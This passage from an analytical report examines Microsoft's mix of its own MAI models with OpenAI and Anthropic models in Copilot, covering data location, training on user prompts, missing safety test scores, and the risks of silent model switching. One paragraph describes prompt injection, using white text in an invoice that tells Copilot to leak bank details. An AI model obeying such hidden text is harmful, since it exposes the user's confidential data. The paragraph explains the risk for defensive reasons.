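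Office Watch overstated one point. It wrote that users have no control over which model answers, then advised them to choose one from the menu. In August 2025 a Microsoft employee had also told customers in general terms that Copilot might send prompts to different models depending on the task, in *Understanding foundation model changes in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (tannerbriggs, 2025). Customers therefore had reason to expect some switching, but no reason to think that Auto might pick a model missing from the menu.

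### Where the data goes

Microsoft sorts the models in its business products by who handles the data. It runs some itself and promises that for these "data does not leave Microsoft". Others come from subprocessors, outside companies that handle customer data on Microsoft's behalf and under its data protection terms. A third group comes from companies that apply their own terms instead. Microsoft's examples of models it runs itself include OpenAI models but not MAI models, although MAI models also fit the description.

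Anthropic became a subprocessor for Microsoft 365 Copilot on January 7, 2026. Customers who used Claude before then had accepted Anthropic's separate terms. The change put Claude under the same Microsoft contract as the rest of Copilot, which includes Microsoft's promise to defend customers against certain copyright claims. But in January, Claude requests were still processed in data centres that were mostly Amazon's and Google's, according to *Data Risks* (Berry, 2026).

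OpenAI's role in handling customer data has also changed. In August 2025 tannerbriggs assured customers that OpenAI was not a subprocessor and received none of their data. That is still true of requests Microsoft runs on its own copies of GPT models. But in 2026 Microsoft also began preparing to use OpenAI's API, with OpenAI as a subprocessor, so the assurance no longer covers every request.

| In Microsoft 365 Copilot | MAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
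|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | Microsoft | Microsoft, or OpenAI through its API | Anthropic |
| Outside company handling data | None | None, or OpenAI for API requests | Anthropic |
| Inside Microsoft's EU Data Boundary | Presumably | Yes, when Microsoft runs it in the region | No |

The EU Data Boundary is Microsoft's commitment to store and process European business customers' data within the region. Anthropic's models fall outside it, so Microsoft left them off by default in the EU, the UK and the four EFTA countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland).

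Microsoft then added a second setting that covers only Claude in Excel, PowerPoint and, later, Word. Microsoft turned it on by default for European organisations that joined after March 25, 2026, and told earlier customers to check their default. A European employer could therefore leave the main Anthropic setting off and still have Claude process its spreadsheets outside the boundary.

An MAI model removes most of these questions. The customer has no extra supplier to approve, and Microsoft can keep the work in its own European data centres. Using MAI also avoids some exceptions to the usual terms. For example, Topedia's *New Microsoft 365 Admin setting to control AI Models in Preview* explains that Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days when customers use certain powerful models, including a preview of Claude Fable 5 in Cowork. These advantages are mainly over Claude and OpenAI's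 API, because a GPT model on Microsoft's own machines has them too.

The gain is smaller still in GitHub Copilot. GitHub ran MAI-Code-1-Flash on Azure and used Amazon, Google and Anthropic to run Claude. It also had agreements under which OpenAI and, for most models, Anthropic kept no customer data. Companies that pay for GitHub's regional service can keep requests within the EU or the United States, and GitHub listed MAI-Code-1-Flash and a range of Claude models for both regions. Regional requests use 10% more credits, whichever company made the model.

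### Training on customers' prompts and code

Microsoft promises business customers that it doesn't use their prompts, Copilot's answers or the company files Copilot draws on to train foundation models, the general-purpose models that Copilot relies on. The promise covers both Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat.

The promise matters more now that Microsoft trains its own text models rather than only buying or licensing them. Microsoft holds the emails and spreadsheets these models work on, so it has more to gain from using them in training. It has already used customers' feedback to evaluate its Excel model, but that is different from training the model on the feedback, and nothing suggests that Microsoft has broken its promise. It could remove any doubt by stating that the promise also covers feedback and the later training that turns a general model into one for Excel.

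On March 25, 2026, GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* that from April 24 it would train models on data from individual developers using Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ unless they opted out. Copilot Business and Enterprise customers are exempt. GitHub can share the data with Microsoft, where a user's opt-out also applies, but GitHub won't give the data to outside model makers for their own training.

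According to GitHub, the policy covers prompts, Copilot's suggestions, the code around the cursor, file names and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. GitHub doesn't train on private code that is only stored, but if a developer uses Copilot on that code, the parts Copilot processes can become training data. Opting out stops future collection but can't undo training that has already happened.

Microsoft used this data almost at once. Its *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) confirms that the company trained the model on prompts from individual Copilot users who had not opted out. Training ended in May, so Microsoft had at most a little over five weeks of prompts. For the August version, it could use about 14 weeks of prompts, because the *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash* (2026) gives July as the latest month of data collection.

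Microsoft used the prompts as practice questions in reinforcement learning, after removing identifying details and images. If a developer had asked Copilot why a loop never ended, for example, the MAI model would write its own answers. Microsoft did not have the model copy the answer the developer had received, which might have come from GPT or Claude.

Microsoft built its Excel model from MAI-Code-1-Flash, so questions from individual programmers on GitHub helped to train a model now used on companies' spreadsheets. Nobody can look up the programmers' text in the model, but language models can sometimes reproduce fragments of their training data, which is one reason for the filtering.

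### Safety documentation

A model card is a developer's summary of a model's purpose, training and test results. Microsoft AI's card for MAI-Code-1-Flash lists three sets of security tests: CyberBench, CyberSecEval and SecRepo. Microsoft AI used them partly to check whether the model wrote vulnerable code. The card also mentions safety tests with Microsoft's filters in place. It gives no scores for any of these tests and reports no evaluation by an outside organisation. Microsoft AI used nearly the same safety text for the August version, again without scores.

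The most important gap for Outlook is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that the assistant will read. An emailed invoice might contain white text telling Copilot to include the company's bank details in its reply. The harness and filters provide some protection, but models differ in how easily such text misleads them, so a good result with GPT doesn't show that MAI will resist it. Some versions of CyberSecEval include prompt-injection tests, but Microsoft AI hasn't specified which version or parts it used.

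Microsoft doesn't appear to have published a model card for the Excel model, though it did publish one for its security model, which it also built from MAI-Code-1-Flash. Further training can change how a model responds to harmful requests or hidden instructions, so the card for MAI-Code-1-Flash is a weak guide to how the Excel model behaves. The two published cards are also inconsistent about languages. Microsoft AI lists only English for MAI-Code-1-Flash, while the *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* lists most official EU languages and others "inherited from MAI-Code-1-Flash".

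OpenAI and Anthropic publish longer documents, called system cards, for their main models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, which became Copilot's default model in late 2025, includes test results for refusing harmful requests and resisting prompt injection, as do Anthropic's cards for Claude. The GPT-5 card also describes tests by outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research.

A frontier model needs more testing than a small coding model because it can do more damage. Microsoft's filters and tools change the results in Excel and Outlook, and the laboratories ran some of these tests outside those products. Even so, a customer comparing the models has scores for GPT and Claude but none for the MAI model in Excel.

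Microsoft has been more open about training data. Its June data summary shows that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 helped to label data and write descriptions of public code for MAI-Code-1-Flash. Microsoft's publicity about avoiding distillation omits this. In September, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) opened a public consultation on how the company's models should behave. A code of conduct could give outsiders a standard to test the models against, but it can't replace test results.

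### When the tested model changes

Suppose a finance team tries Copilot on 100 old reports and finds serious errors in two. It decides that checking one report in ten is enough. If the team produces 100 reports a month, about 1.8 faulty ones get through. Auto then starts using a different model, which makes serious errors in 6% of reports, and 5.4 faulty reports a month get through. The reviewer would find an error only about once every seven weeks, so the team could take months to notice. (These numbers are invented, and a new model could just as easily make fewer errors.)

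Microsoft advises customers against doing a new risk assessment when a model changes. In the August 2025 post, tannerbriggs explained that data handling, security settings and the surrounding safety systems stay the same. Microsoft itself reviews new models and tests them with simulated attacks before releasing them in stages. If a customer's own rules require a review, its Microsoft account team can provide documents and help.

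This answers questions about privacy well but questions about accuracy poorly, since the finance team's data could stay secure while its reports got worse. The post also predates Microsoft 365 Copilot's use of Claude and MAI models, and it carries a disclaimer that it is not a contractual commitment.

Microsoft would find it hard to let every customer approve every model change. Copilot received several new OpenAI and Anthropic models in 2026, and customers who want improvements can't also expect the product to stay exactly as they tested it. But Microsoft could show the model's name beside each answer and announce new models in advance, as GitHub already does with its model menu and retirement dates.

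Until then, the finance team can rerun its 100 old reports every month. Office Watch advises companies to test each Copilot feature separately, because Microsoft can change the model behind one feature without changing the others. If its staff use Auto, the team should use it for these tests too, because testing a model chosen by name wouldn't show which requests Auto had started sending to other models.
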